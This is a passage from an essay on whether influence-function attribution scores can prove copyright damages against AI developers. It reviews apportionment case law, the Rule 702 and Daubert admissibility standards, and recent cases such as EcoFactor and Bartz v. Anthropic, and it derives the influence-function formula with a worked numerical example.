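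The playwrights appealed, pointing out that the statute promised them "all the profits". They argued that studios would have little reason to buy rights if a plagiarist could keep 80% of its gains. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corp* (1940), because the statute covers only profits made from the infringement and is meant to compensate owners, not punish infringers. The Court affirmed the one-fifth share and required only a "reasonable approximation", which expert testimony could help supply. Before adjustments to the accounts, one fifth came to about $118,000, nearly four times the price MGM had declined to pay.

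*Frank Music v. MGM* concerned a Las Vegas hotel revue in which one of the ten acts used songs from the musical *Kismet*. The trial judge first set the owners' share of the profits at $22,000. In 1985 the Ninth Circuit called this grossly inadequate, since it came to about $13 per performance. It also refused to let the hotel deduct general overhead without showing that it had helped to produce the show. In 1989 the Ninth Circuit awarded the owners 9% of the show's $6.1 million profit, or $551,844. It added 2% of the profits from the hotel and casino, another $699,963, because the show drew in guests who then gambled. The 9% is close to the 10% that counting acts would give. The judges based the 2% on little more than their sense of proportion, and said that the owner should have the benefit of the doubt.

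These decisions are the best argument that attribution evidence need not be precise. Hand relied on the impressions of people in the film business, who all testified for the studio. An expert who has measured a model's behavior and can report how often the method is wrong would seem to offer stronger evidence. Hand also thought it was better to divide the profits roughly than not to divide them at all.

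The argument has limits. Hand could be generous to the copyright owner because the infringer had the burden of separating the profits, but a publisher claiming a lost license fee does not have that advantage. Judges now also screen expert methods under Rule 702 before a jury hears them. *Sheldon* involved one play and one film, whereas a chatbot may have been trained on the works of a million owners. Hand awarded 20% of the profits, which was five thirds of the experts' highest estimate. If training data accounted for 60% of a chatbot's profit and every owner received five thirds of its true share, the owners would take the entire profit, leaving no credit for the engineers or the hardware.

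Some publishers will argue that they should receive all of a developer's profits. In *Callaghan v. Myers* (1888), an infringer copied volumes of court decisions in which the plaintiff owned his own contributions but not the judges' opinions, much as Thomson Reuters owns its headnotes. The Supreme Court could not separate the profits and awarded the plaintiff all of them, reasoning that the person who mixes lawful and unlawful material must bear the consequences. Training mixes material more thoroughly than printing does. But Hand read *Callaghan* as a case where the infringer had made no effort to separate the profits, and the Second Circuit later wrote in *Lewis Orgel and the Michie Company v. Clark Boardman Co., Ltd* (1962) that such rulings do not apply when there is enough evidence for a division. A developer with a serious attribution study would probably avoid paying all its profits,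 while one that had destroyed its training records would be at greater risk of having to do so.

In *Sheldon*, the Supreme Court also quoted an older patent decision that measured profits by the infringer's advantage over "other means then open to the public". A developer could use that measure to point to substitute novels, as it could under factor 9 of the *Georgia-Pacific* list.

### Pricing the license that nobody bought

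Davis had also asked for the $2.5 million license fee that he said Gap should have paid him. His only real evidence of a price was that a magazine had once paid him $50 to publish a photograph of a musician wearing his eyewear. The trial judge thought any fee too speculative, but the Second Circuit held that an owner can recover the fair market value of a license for the use the infringer actually made. Market value is an objective test, so the amount Davis wanted to charge was irrelevant. The $50 payment was enough evidence for his claim to proceed, although no evidence supported a fee of $2.5 million.

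This resembles the hypothetical negotiation that patent courts use, and it also suits publishers who already sell training licenses. Attribution scores might help adjust the price of an earlier license, for example if that license covered cookbooks and the suit is about novels.

Damages based on a license fee suit bloggers much less well. A blogger who has never sold a license may be able to prove a fee of only $50, or none, and cannot recover statutory damages for unregistered posts. The owners who most need attribution evidence therefore have the smallest claims from which to pay for it.

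### Trade secret owners who claimed everything at once

Some training data is valuable because it is secret. For example, a former employee might give an AI company a manufacturer's private records of how its machines fail. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets the owner recover its losses and the defendant's unjust enrichment, or a reasonable royalty instead. Courts have been stricter about dividing these awards than Hand was in the playwrights' case.

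In January 2026, the Fifth Circuit decided *Trinseo Europe GmbH v. Kellogg Brown & Root, L.L.C* (Ramirez, 2026), a case about a process for making polycarbonate, the plastic in eyeglass lenses. Trinseo claimed that an engineering firm, a retired engineer and his companies had taken ten trade secrets. Its damages expert calculated one total, assuming they had taken all ten. He gave no value for any single secret or smaller group, and no method for calculating one. Before trial, the judge let him testify but called this all-or-nothing approach a gamble.

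The jury found that only four of the ten alleged trade secrets qualified, and awarded more than $75 million. The trial judge reduced the award to zero because jurors had no basis for valuing those four, and the Fifth Circuit affirmed. Trinseo kept an order forbidding further use of the secrets but received no money. It petitioned for Supreme Court review in June, and the docket in *Trinseo Europe GmbH v. Kellogg Brown & Root, L.L.C.* (2026) lists the petition for the justices' September 28 conference.

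Judge Irma Ramirez wrote that an owner could value each secret, value a group of them, or give jurors a method for doing so, and she did not demand precision. She distinguished Trinseo's case from *EchoSpan v. Medallia*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit case in which the jury found that the defendant had taken one secret out of nine. Jurors there could understand the secrets without an expert, and had heard that the one taken was the "core" tool on which everything else depended. Trinseo's experts had named several different parts of the process as the core, including parts that the jury did not accept as secrets.

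The dispute between Ford and the software company Versata once looked like a similar warning. Versata accused Ford of taking four trade secrets in software for configuring vehicles. In 2018 the trial judge excluded Versata's damages expert, in part because the expert had not divided his figure among the secrets. After a trial in 2022, the jury found that Ford had taken three of the four and awarded $22.4 million, plus $82.3 million for breach of contract. The judge cut the trade secret award to zero and the contract award to $3. He said jurors could not tell how long Ford would have needed to develop the three secrets itself.

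In May 2026 the Federal Circuit reversed much of this in *Versata Software, LLC v. Ford Motor Company* (FindLaw). It ordered a new trial on trade secret damages because the judge had wrongly barred Versata from claiming unjust enrichment. It did not decide whether the expert's failure to apportion his figure was a good reason to exclude him, so *Versata* is now weak support for a strict rule. The court also restored the contract award. Versata's lawyer had offered the jury three annual license fees to multiply by 7.5 years, and the award almost exactly matched the total for the lowest fee, $10.95 million a year. Experts on both sides had explained that this fee excluded $4 million a year for support services.

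In a different case, a Sixth Circuit panel asked in October 2026 whether a $13.2 million award of Ford's profits included money from features unrelated to the trade secrets, according to Law360's *6th Circ. Weighs Ford's $13M Trade Secrets Verdict*.

Two differences help reconcile *Sheldon* and *Trinseo*. Hand had rough evidence about what MGM took, while Trinseo's detailed figure was for something the jury did not find. The burden of proof also differed, since MGM had to separate out its own contribution and Trinseo had to separate out the value of its secrets.

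Copyright plaintiffs could easily repeat Trinseo's mistake, because the number of infringed works often changes during a case. In the ROSS litigation, an expert who had valued all 2,830 headnotes as one group would have had to start again when the judge found infringement of only 2,243. ROSS has since asked the full Third Circuit to reconsider its loss on fair use, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

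Attribution has an advantage here because a method that scores each work lets jurors recalculate the award for whichever works they find infringed. If they find that 150 of the publisher's 400 novels were infringed, they can add up those 150 scores. The total is only as reliable as the assumption that a group's effect equals the sum of its works' scores, so a careful expert would also measure the effect of some smaller groups directly before trial.

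### Bartz and the flat payment per book

The largest payment so far for copying by an AI company did not depend on attribution. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of *Bartz v. Anthropic* in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (July 20, 2026). The settlement covers 482,460 books and pays about $3,000 for each, before fees and costs. Owners had claimed 91.3% of the books by mid-April. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments, about 70% of each award, were scheduled for the week of November 23.

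Every book earns the same amount, whether it is a bestseller or an obscure textbook. That amount is four times the $750 minimum for statutory damages. To make statutory damages available, the class included only books with timely copyright registrations. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, but the list of covered books was much shorter because many copies were duplicates and others were excluded by the registration rule or other limits.

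The Associated Press (2026) reported that Anthropic used the pirated copies to train Claude, but the approval order records Anthropic's statement that no part of the two pirated collections was in the training data of any commercially released model. If that is right, a leave-one-out score for those copies would be zero, and the authors would have had trouble linking Claude's revenue to the infringement to claim a share of the profits. The settlement still paid about $3,000 per book.

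That figure is a poor guide to the value of training, though other owners will cite it as the price of a book. Anthropic paid to end claims about past piracy and copying when it faced damages of up to $150,000 per work. It did not buy permission for future use, and the authors kept their claims about Claude's outputs. In *LaserDynamics*, the disc drive case, the Federal Circuit held that the trial judge should have excluded a license that another company had signed to settle on the eve of trial, because the pressure of litigation had distorted the price.

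### Whether a class can prove individual shares

Few authors can afford to sue an AI company alone, so many of these cases are proposed class actions, in which a few plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position. Under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a class seeking damages must show that common questions predominate over individual ones.

Chang, in a note for New York University's *Journal of Intellectual Property and Entertainment Law*, argues that classes seeking actual damages in AI copyright cases cannot meet this test. For each work, the court would have to determine whether the developer used it, how it affected the model and whether its owner suffered concrete harm. Chang considers statutory damages an unfair way around the problem, because the registration requirement shuts out creators who lack money or produce many works. She suggests that judges certify classes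 only for shared questions of liability and appoint technical experts as special masters.

The law professors Nguyen and Porter reply that class actions are meant for conduct that affects many people in essentially the same way, and they argue that copying works for training does this. They concede that claims about outputs are harder to certify. *Bartz* supports them in part, since the trial judge certified a class of book owners in 2025. But it does not refute Chang's claim about actual damages, because the class could seek statutory damages and nobody had to work out what each book contributed. Anthropic had also asked the Ninth Circuit to review the certification, and the case settled before the court decided whether to do so.

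Both sides can cite Supreme Court decisions. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), cable subscribers proposed four theories of how Comcast raised prices, and the trial judge accepted one. Their expert's $875 million model combined all four, so the Court rejected class certification. Trinseo lost its award for much the same reason. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), however, the Court let meat-processing workers prove their unpaid time with averages from a sample, because each worker could have relied on the same sample in an individual suit.

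Chang's question about how each work affected the model might then have a common answer. An expert could use one attribution method and the developer's records to score every work in the class. Under *Tyson*, the test would be whether an author suing alone could have used that score to prove the share due to one book.

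## What expert evidence must show before a court will hear it

An author who wants to use an attribution score to prove the share due to one book must first persuade the judge to admit it. The judge decides whether evidence is admissible, meaning whether the jury may hear it. The jury then decides how much weight to give it, and may give it none. Admissibility is a formality for most witnesses, but experts may offer opinions about things nobody in the courtroom saw, and jurors can find it hard to tell whether an impressive method is sound. US law therefore makes the judge a gatekeeper who excludes unreliable expert testimony.

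### The four conditions of Rule 702

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a witness with the right knowledge, skill, experience, training or education testify as an expert on four conditions. The Federal Circuit's *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025) reproduces them in full. In short:

- (a) the expert's knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
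- (c) it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

An expert for the publisher with 400 novels could fail any of these requirements. She fails (a) if she measures the model's arithmetic when the dispute is about its stories, and (b) if she has no evidence that the novels were in the training data. She fails (c) if nobody has shown that her method predicts the effect of retraining. She fails (d) if she applied a sound method to an older model than the one customers paid for.

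An amendment that took effect in December 2023 added that the side offering the expert must show the judge that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony meets the conditions. Condition (d) used to require that the expert had applied the methods reliably, and the amendment reworded it to focus on whether the opinion stays within what the methods can support. The committee that drafted the amendment said many courts had wrongly treated conditions (b) and (d) as questions of weight for the jury. The Federal Circuit regards the amendment as a clarification, not a new standard, but it still makes it harder for a judge to admit an expert's testimony and leave objections to cross-examination.

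The party offering an expert's opinion must show that the expert reached it reliably, but does not have to prove that it is right. A judge can therefore admit an opinion she thinks is probably wrong, and two experts with opposite conclusions can both testify.

Defendants as well as plaintiffs may offer expert evidence. A developer that uses an attribution study to meet its burden under section 504(b) must show that the study satisfies Rule 702.

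### Daubert, Joiner and Kumho Tire

The Supreme Court explained what "reliable" means in three decisions. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, for their children's birth defects. The lower courts excluded the families' experts because other scientists did not generally accept their methods. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was only one consideration. It suggested that judges ask whether a method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. These questions are now called the Daubert factors.

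Attribution does well on peer review, since researchers have published on it for years. When *Daubert* returned to the Ninth Circuit, the court added that research done independently of litigation deserves more trust. This also helps attribution, which researchers developed to understand models rather than to win lawsuits. Attribution does worse on standards, because no standards body appears to have settled which behavior an expert should score or what unit should receive the score. On general acceptance, opposing counsel can quote Wührl and colleagues, who consider attribution for language models largely unsolved. Testing and error rates depend on comparisons with retrained models.

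In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on PCBs, chemicals he had been exposed to at work. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice injected with massive doses. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion, and need not accept one connected to the data only by the expert's say-so.

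Retraining a commercial model is far more expensive than retraining a small one, so an expert may have to support a score for a large model with tests on small ones, much as a toxicologist may use studies of mice to draw conclusions about people. That doesn't by itself rule out the testimony, because scientists often extrapolate, but the expert needs a reason to think the result carries over. Converting a score into a sum of money needs separate support. A machine learning expert who testifies that novels with 2% of the total score earned 2% of the revenue is relying on say-so alone.

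*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to engineers and other experts who rely on experience. A tire expert had examined a blown-out tire by sight and touch, and blamed a defect because he did not find at least two of four signs of misuse. The Court upheld his exclusion. It said the Daubert factors are flexible, but experts must be as rigorous in court as in their ordinary work. An attribution expert should therefore expect to be asked whether AI companies rely on attribution scores when they decide which data to buy. If they run small training experiments instead, she will have to explain why she did not run them too.

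### EcoFactor v. Google

EcoFactor owned a patent on the operation of smart thermostats and sued Google over its Nest thermostats. Its damages expert, David Kennedy, proposed a royalty per thermostat, which the published opinion gives only as $X. He took that rate from three settlements in which Daikin, Schneider Electric and Johnson Controls each paid EcoFactor a lump sum. Kennedy told the jury that these companies had agreed to $X per unit and that Google should pay the same.

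The agreements did not support him. Each began with a recital that EcoFactor had accepted the lump sum based on what it believed was a reasonable royalty of $X. None stated that the other company shared this belief, and the Schneider agreement's recital expressly stated that Schneider did not. The payment clauses in the Daikin and Schneider agreements added that the amount "is not based upon sales and does not reflect or constitute a royalty".

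Kennedy also relied on EcoFactor's chief executive, Shayan Habib, who testified that each lump sum was $X multiplied by the licensee's past and projected sales. But neither Habib nor anyone else at EcoFactor had seen those sales figures.

Google asked the trial judge to exclude Kennedy. The judge refused, saying only that Google could cross-examine him, and the jury awarded EcoFactor about $20 million. In 2024 a three-judge Federal Circuit panel upheld the award. According to Fish & Richardson's *Federal Circuit signals tension in expert testimony jurisprudence*, the majority thought cross-examination was the best way to handle disputes over how Kennedy derived his rate.

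In May 2025 the full court disagreed, eight to two, and ordered a new trial on damages. Chief Judge Kimberly Moore accepted that royalties involve estimates and that experts can reasonably differ about them. But Kennedy's opinion rested on the factual premise that three companies had agreed to a rate, and the contracts contradicted it. He could have used the contracts to show what rate EcoFactor would accept, but not that its licensees had agreed to pay it.

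The court also held that a judge must look only at the evidence in the record that the expert relied on. In emails, Johnson had asked whether the "rates" applied to all licensees, and EcoFactor answered that they did. Kennedy had not relied on those emails, so they could not make his testimony admissible.

Judge Jimmie Reyna, in dissent, accused the majority of turning a dispute about evidence into one about how to read contracts, an issue neither side had argued. He also thought any error was harmless, because jurors had seen $X in the licenses and heard it from Habib, and had apparently chosen a much lower rate. Judge Leonard Stark thought a reasonable jury could have believed Kennedy. He read the decision as covering only testimony that undoubtedly contradicts the facts behind it, and worried that trial judges would use it to decide factual disputes themselves. The majority is persuasive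 about Daikin and Schneider. It is less persuasive about Johnson, whose license did not disclaim a royalty, although the lawsuit Johnson settled had not involved this patent.

The court declined to consider whether Kennedy had apportioned properly, so *EcoFactor* concerns the facts behind an expert's opinion. An attribution expert could easily make a similar mistake by assuming that a developer trained its commercial chatbot on a pirated library when the developer's records show that it used the library only for experiments. Careful scoring would not correct that error. She also needs to include her validation tests in her own report, because a good test elsewhere in the record won't help if she did not rely on it.

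### How Barry v. DePuy read the decision

Eight months later, Judge Stark wrote for the majority in the Federal Circuit's *Barry v. DePuy Synthes Companies* (2026). Mark Barry, a surgeon, owned patents on ways of straightening a twisted spine by moving several vertebrae at once. Surgeons could use DePuy's tools with or without infringing the patents, so Barry had to show how often they infringed.

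Barry used a chain of experts. Walid Yassir, a professor of orthopedic surgery, identified the infringing ways of assembling the tools. David Neal, a survey expert, invited about 4,000 people to take a survey on how they used the tools, and 164 surgeons completed it. A damages expert then used Neal's results to estimate that there were at least 610,000 infringing operations. An attribution case would probably need a similar chain of experts, starting with an engineer and ending with an economist.

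The trial judge let Yassir and Neal testify, but midway through the trial he excluded all of Neal's testimony and the key part of Yassir's. He found that Neal had not properly defined the survey population, used a random sample, checked whether the surgeons who didn't respond differed from those who did, or tested the questions in advance. He thought Yassir had contradicted the court's definition of the patent term "handle means". Without the excluded testimony, Barry could not prove infringement, and the judge entered judgment for DePuy.

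The Federal Circuit reversed 2–1 and ordered a new trial at which both experts may testify. It found that Yassir had applied the court's definition in a way that jurors could accept or reject. As the law firm Klarquist explains, the majority thought the flaws in Neal's survey might reduce its weight but did not justify excluding it. Judge Sharon Prost dissented, citing *EcoFactor* and the 2023 amendment. BakerHostetler's *Gatekeeping in Flux (Again?)* notes that Stark and Prost were also on opposite sides in *EcoFactor*.

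The two decisions can be reconciled without attributing the difference to which judges heard each appeal, and Judge Richard Taranto joined the majority in both. Kennedy's premise contradicted his own evidence, while Neal had measured the right thing imperfectly. On this reading, an attribution score with a wide margin of error is more like Neal's survey, and a score for a model that never trained on the novels is more like Kennedy's royalty.

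This distinction may not last, since the 2023 amendment was meant to stop judges from leaving too many flaws to the jury. DePuy asked the full Federal Circuit whether a panel may still treat an unrepresentative survey as a question of weight, according to Fed Circuit Blog's *Barry v. DePuy Synthes Companies*. The court denied rehearing in June 2026. DePuy then applied to the Supreme Court for more time, saying that the case raises a recurring question about how Rule 702 divides authority between judge and jury (DePuy, 2026). The Supreme Court granted an extension to November 14 (*No. 26A294*, 2026).

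Neither decision binds a court hearing a copyright case. Even in patent cases, the Federal Circuit follows the regional appeals court on general questions of evidence. Many AI copyright suits are in California, where the Ninth Circuit's *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025) matters more. That court rejected any presumption in favor of admitting experts and upheld the exclusion of a doctor who had not reliably ruled out obesity as a cause of his patient's cancer. An attribution expert in California should be ready to explain why other training data could not account for the result.

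### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it doesn't cover a computer's output offered without an expert to explain it. The federal judiciary's rules committee proposed Rule 707 to cover such evidence and took public comments from August 2025 to February 2026. Under the published draft, the evidence would have to meet Rule 702's four conditions. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

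Rule 707 is not in force. Several judicial bodies and the Supreme Court must approve a federal rule, and Congress then has a period to object, so Rule 707 could not take effect before December 2027 on the ordinary timetable.

Rule 707 would make little difference to most attribution evidence, because Rule 702 already covers an expert who computes scores and testifies about them. It could matter if a developer sold a tool that displayed the "top sources" for each answer, and a publisher offered screenshots through an employee who did not know how the tool worked. Some critics fear that the rule would encourage this practice, because it seems to let parties use technical evidence without paying for an expert.

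### DNA software and conjoint surveys

Courts already admit computational evidence that jurors cannot check for themselves. When several people have touched a gun, a laboratory may find a mixture of their DNA that no analyst can separate by eye. Programs such as STRmix calculate a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the mixture would be if the suspect had contributed to it than if he had not.

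In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), STRmix gave a ratio of 49 million to one for a man accused of possessing a gun. The trial judge excluded the result, but the Sixth Circuit reversed. It cited more than 50 peer-reviewed articles and a study that tested the program on people whose DNA was known not to be in a mixture. The program wrongly linked these people to the mixture about 1% of the time, usually with low ratios.

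The defense reasonably objected that Gissantaner's alleged share of the DNA was only 7%. In 2016 a council of presidential science advisers had endorsed such software only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. The Sixth Circuit admitted the evidence anyway. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court gave a defendant's experts access to the source code of TrueAllele, a competing program, so they could look for errors.

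DNA analysts can cheaply test a program by mixing samples from known people and checking whether it gets the answer right. The equivalent test for attribution is retraining, which is rarely feasible for a commercial model. Opposing counsel can also cite the 20% limit and ask whether anyone has validated attribution scores for works that make up as small a part of the training data as these novels do.

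Conjoint surveys are closer to apportionment. A researcher shows people imaginary products with different features and prices, asks which they would choose, and calculates how much each feature matters to them. Companies have long used these surveys to design and price products.

In *Oracle v. Google* (2012), Oracle used a consumer survey to value features of Android that it said infringed its rights in Java. Judge William Alsup, who later presided over *Bartz*, let Oracle use the survey to compare some of these features with each other, but not to estimate how much market share they had won for Android. The survey covered only seven features and omitted others that buyers care about, such as battery life. Alsup thought the omission made respondents pay more attention to Oracle's features than real buyers would.

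An attribution expert who tests a chatbot only on requests for fiction creates the same distortion. A judge could follow Alsup and admit the expert's scores as evidence of how one publisher's novels compare with another's, but not of how much either publisher's novels mattered to the business.

### Challenges to experts in AI copyright cases

No reported challenge in an AI copyright case seems to have involved attribution scores yet. The best-documented challenge is in *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, a proposed class action by authors and artists in the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs filed the motion on December 30, 2025, though it is sometimes described as a January 2026 motion, and Google (2026) opposed it on January 6.

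The plaintiffs' lawyers, Weaver, Saveri and colleagues (2025), asked Judge Eumi Lee in *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion to Exclude the Testimony* to exclude two experts whose testimony Google had offered against class certification. William Patry was Google's senior copyright counsel for over 17 years and now works at a law firm that represents technology companies. He wrote that copyright registrations can be inaccurate and that checking who owns each work may require separate inquiries. Ryan Sullivan, an economist, criticized the opposing economist's analysis of harm to the licensing market.

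The motion mainly objects that both men gave legal opinions. Only a judge can decide whether individual questions prevent a class action, or whether training is fair use, and Weaver and colleagues argue that Sullivan assumed the answer to the fair use question. They also call Patry unqualified and partisan, and say he relied on his experience without explaining a method. They say he overlooked contrary evidence, such as the fact that applicants certify their registrations under penalty of perjury. They also point out that Patry wrote that each examiner at the Copyright Office would have to review about 50,000 applications a year, when his own figures of 500,000 applications and 110 examiners give about 4,500.

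The objection to legal opinions is strong against Patry, whose report reads in places like a legal brief. It may be weaker against Sullivan, because economists often have to assume a legal outcome before they can calculate anything. A damages expert, for example, normally assumes that the defendant is liable. The objection depends on whether the expert presents this as an assumption. An attribution expert should likewise testify about what a model would have done without certain works, and not claim that profits are legally "attributable to" those works.

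Judge Lee does not appear to have ruled on the motion. She stayed discovery and held the class certification hearing on February 20, 2026 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re Google Generative AI Litigation*). At the hearing she weighed whether it was practical to group so many claims into classes, and Google's many content licenses were a central issue (Bloomberg Law's *Google's Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit*, 2026). Class certification was still undecided in mid-October, when both sides opposed a request by textbook authors to join the case. Google argued that the textbook authors' own points showed that ownership, licensing and damages must be proved for each work (PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors' bid*, 2026).

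Judges have also struck expert evidence for reasons unrelated to scientific method, as Judge Stein did with the study of AI-generated books in *In re OpenAI*. In *Concord Music v. Anthropic*, a data scientist at Anthropic submitted a declaration about how many Claude conversations to sample. The declaration cited a real article under the wrong title and authors because Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format the citation. In May 2025, the magistrate judge struck the paragraph that relied on the article.

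An attribution expert can use the questions below to prepare, and a judge can ask them at a hearing before trial.

| Requirement | Question for the attribution expert | Answer likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | Have you trained models and used this method before? | "I have advised technology companies for 20 years." |
| Rule 702(a): helpfulness | Does the score measure something the jury has to decide? | "It measures the model's overall loss." |
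| Rule 702(b): facts and data | What shows that these works were used to train the model that earned the money? | "The publisher's chief executive told me." |
| Rule 702(c): testing | Has anyone compared the scores with models retrained without the works? | "The formula is mathematically sound." |
| Rule 702(c): error rate | How large are the errors for works that form this small a part of the data? | "The method is accurate on average." |
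| Rule 702(c): standards | Who chose the settings, and would other reasonable settings change the result? | "I used my professional judgment." |
| Rule 702(c): peer review and acceptance | Do researchers accept the method for this purpose? | "It has thousands of citations." |
| Rule 702(d): application | Did you run the tested version of the method on the right model? | "I used a faster version on a similar model." |
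| *Joiner*: analytical gap | How do you get from the score to your conclusion? | "A 2% score means 2% of the revenue." |
| *Kumho Tire*: professional rigor | Would you rely on this score to decide which data to buy? | "No, I would run an experiment." |

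## How influence scores are computed

The direct way to find the leave-one-out effect, f(θ̂₋z) − f(θ̂), is to retrain the model without the work. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn et al., 2024) estimates that one training pass over a large language model's data often costs more than $1 million. At that price, retraining once for each of the 482,460 books in the *Bartz* settlement would cost more than $482 billion. A careful expert would want several runs per book, because training twice on identical data produces two different models when the starting parameters and the order of the data are random.

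### Deriving the formula

Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s to find the data points that most affect a fitted model. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) slightly change the weight of an example instead of deleting the example, because they can use calculus to find how a model responds to a slight change.

Suppose there are n training examples. Write ℓ(z, θ) for the loss on example z when the parameters are θ, and R(θ) for the average loss over all n examples. Ideal training finds the parameters θ̂ that make R as small as possible. Now give z a little extra weight, ε, and let θ̂(ε) be the parameters that minimize

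R(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ).

If ε is zero, this is the original model. Each example has weight 1/n in the average, so setting ε to −1/n removes z.

At the lowest point of a curve the slope is zero. Writing ∇ for the gradient, the list of slopes, this means that

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

The next step is to differentiate this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0. The first term changes because the parameters move, and the amount depends on the Hessian, H. This is a table of second derivatives that records how fast each slope of R changes as each parameter changes, or in other words how sharply the loss curves. The second term changes by the gradient of the loss on z. The two changes must cancel:

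H · dθ̂/dε + ∇ℓ(z, θ̂) = 0, so dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂).

H⁻¹ is the inverse of H, and multiplying by it is the matrix version of dividing by H. Multiplying both sides by −1/n gives the estimated change in the parameters when z is gone:

θ̂₋z − θ̂ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂).

The expert cares about a behavior f, not the parameters themselves, so she multiplies by the slopes of f:

f(θ̂₋z) − f(θ̂) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂).

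The ᵀ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient of the loss on z is the direction in which removing z would push the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a distance. The parameters move far in directions where the loss is flat, because moving there barely raises the loss on the other examples, and they move little where it is steep. The gradient of f then gives how much that movement changes the behavior.

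When f is a loss, a positive score again means that z helped. Koh and Liang report the effect of adding weight to z, which reverses the sign. Two experts who agree on the effect of z can therefore present scores with opposite signs.

### Removing one number from an average

For example, a model with one parameter, θ, might learn the average of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Its loss on a number z is ½(θ − z)², which has slope θ − z and curvature 1. Training sets the parameter to θ̂ = 6. Without the 10, training would set it to 5, so the true leave-one-out effect on the parameter is −1.

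The slope of the loss on 10 is 6 − 10 = −4, the Hessian is 1, and n is 5. The formula therefore predicts (1/5) × (−4) = −0.8.

The prediction is too small because the formula uses the curvature of the full dataset. Each of the five numbers contributes one unit of curvature, so removing the 10 leaves four units. The formula divides −4 by five, but dividing by four gives the correct change of −1. An intermediate line in Koh and Liang's derivation includes a term for the removed example's curvature and gives exactly −1. The final formula drops that term because it hardly matters when n is large. With a million numbers, the error would be one part in a million.

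An expert can correct for the missing curvature. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) starts from an older formula, the one-step Newton approximation, which divides by one minus the removed example's share of the curvature. Here the divisor is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, and −0.8 divided by 0.8 is −1.

The formula's error is larger when a group is removed. The formula gives −0.4 for the 8 and −0.8 for the 10, a total of −1.2, but removing both numbers lowers the average to 4, a change of −2. Adding the exact leave-one-out effects, −0.5 and −1, also falls short, at −1.5. The error could be large even for a group that is a tiny share of a chatbot's training data, such as a publisher's 400 novels. If those novels are nearly the only source for some behavior, such as writing about a particular fictional world, they supply most of the relevant curvature.

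Estimating the change in a behavior, rather than in the parameter, adds another error. If f is the loss on a test number of 7, removing the 10 raises it from 0.5 to 2, an increase of 1.5. The formula predicts an increase of 0.8, partly because it treats f as a linear function of the parameter.

### Assumptions that neural networks break

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, that training reached it, and that removing an example is a small change. An expert who adds up the scores of several examples also assumes that their effects are additive. Neural networks violate all of these assumptions.

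Many sets of parameters can fit a large network's training data about equally well, and the set it ends up with depends on its random starting point. In some directions the loss is flat or curves downward, so H may have no inverse, or an inverse that gives meaningless results. Developers also often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so part of the difference between the original model and a retrained one can come from extra training rather than the missing work.

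Influence scores also depend on which checkpoint, or saved copy of the model from a point in training, the expert uses to compute the gradients. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to learn the features of animals and plants. Early in training, the example of a dog helped the network learn about sparrows, because it was still learning to tell animals from plants. The same example hindered learning about sparrows later, when the network was learning to tell mammals from birds. An expert who scored the same work at two checkpoints could therefore get scores with opposite signs.

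Koh and Liang knew about some of these problems and tested their formula on a network of 2,616 parameters that had not finished training. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But they measured the actual changes by continuing training from the network's existing parameters instead of retraining from scratch, and this difference turned out to be important.

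### Damping and the proximal Bregman response

Researchers make H invertible by damping, which adds a small positive number λ to the curvature in every direction. They often also replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a related table that has no negative curvature for the usual losses. In the averaging example, a λ of 0.25 raises the curvature from 1 to 1.25 and shrinks the predicted change from −0.8 to −0.64. In a large model, damping shrinks the contributions of some directions much more than others. Choe and colleagues show that it multiplies each direction's contribution by c/(c + λ), where c is the curvature in that direction. With a λ of 0.01, a direction of curvature 1 keeps 99% of its contribution, and one of curvature 0.0001 keeps only 1%.

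Damping therefore changes what the score estimates. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) separates the difference between influence scores and retraining results into five parts. The first arises because the formula describes small changes to the finished model, while retraining starts from scratch. The second comes from damping, which has the same effect as penalizing the parameters for moving away from their current values. The third comes from stopping training early. The other two are approximation errors, from treating curves as straight lines and from inverting the Hessian inexactly. These two errors were much smaller than the other three parts in models ranging from small image classifiers to a two-layer language model.

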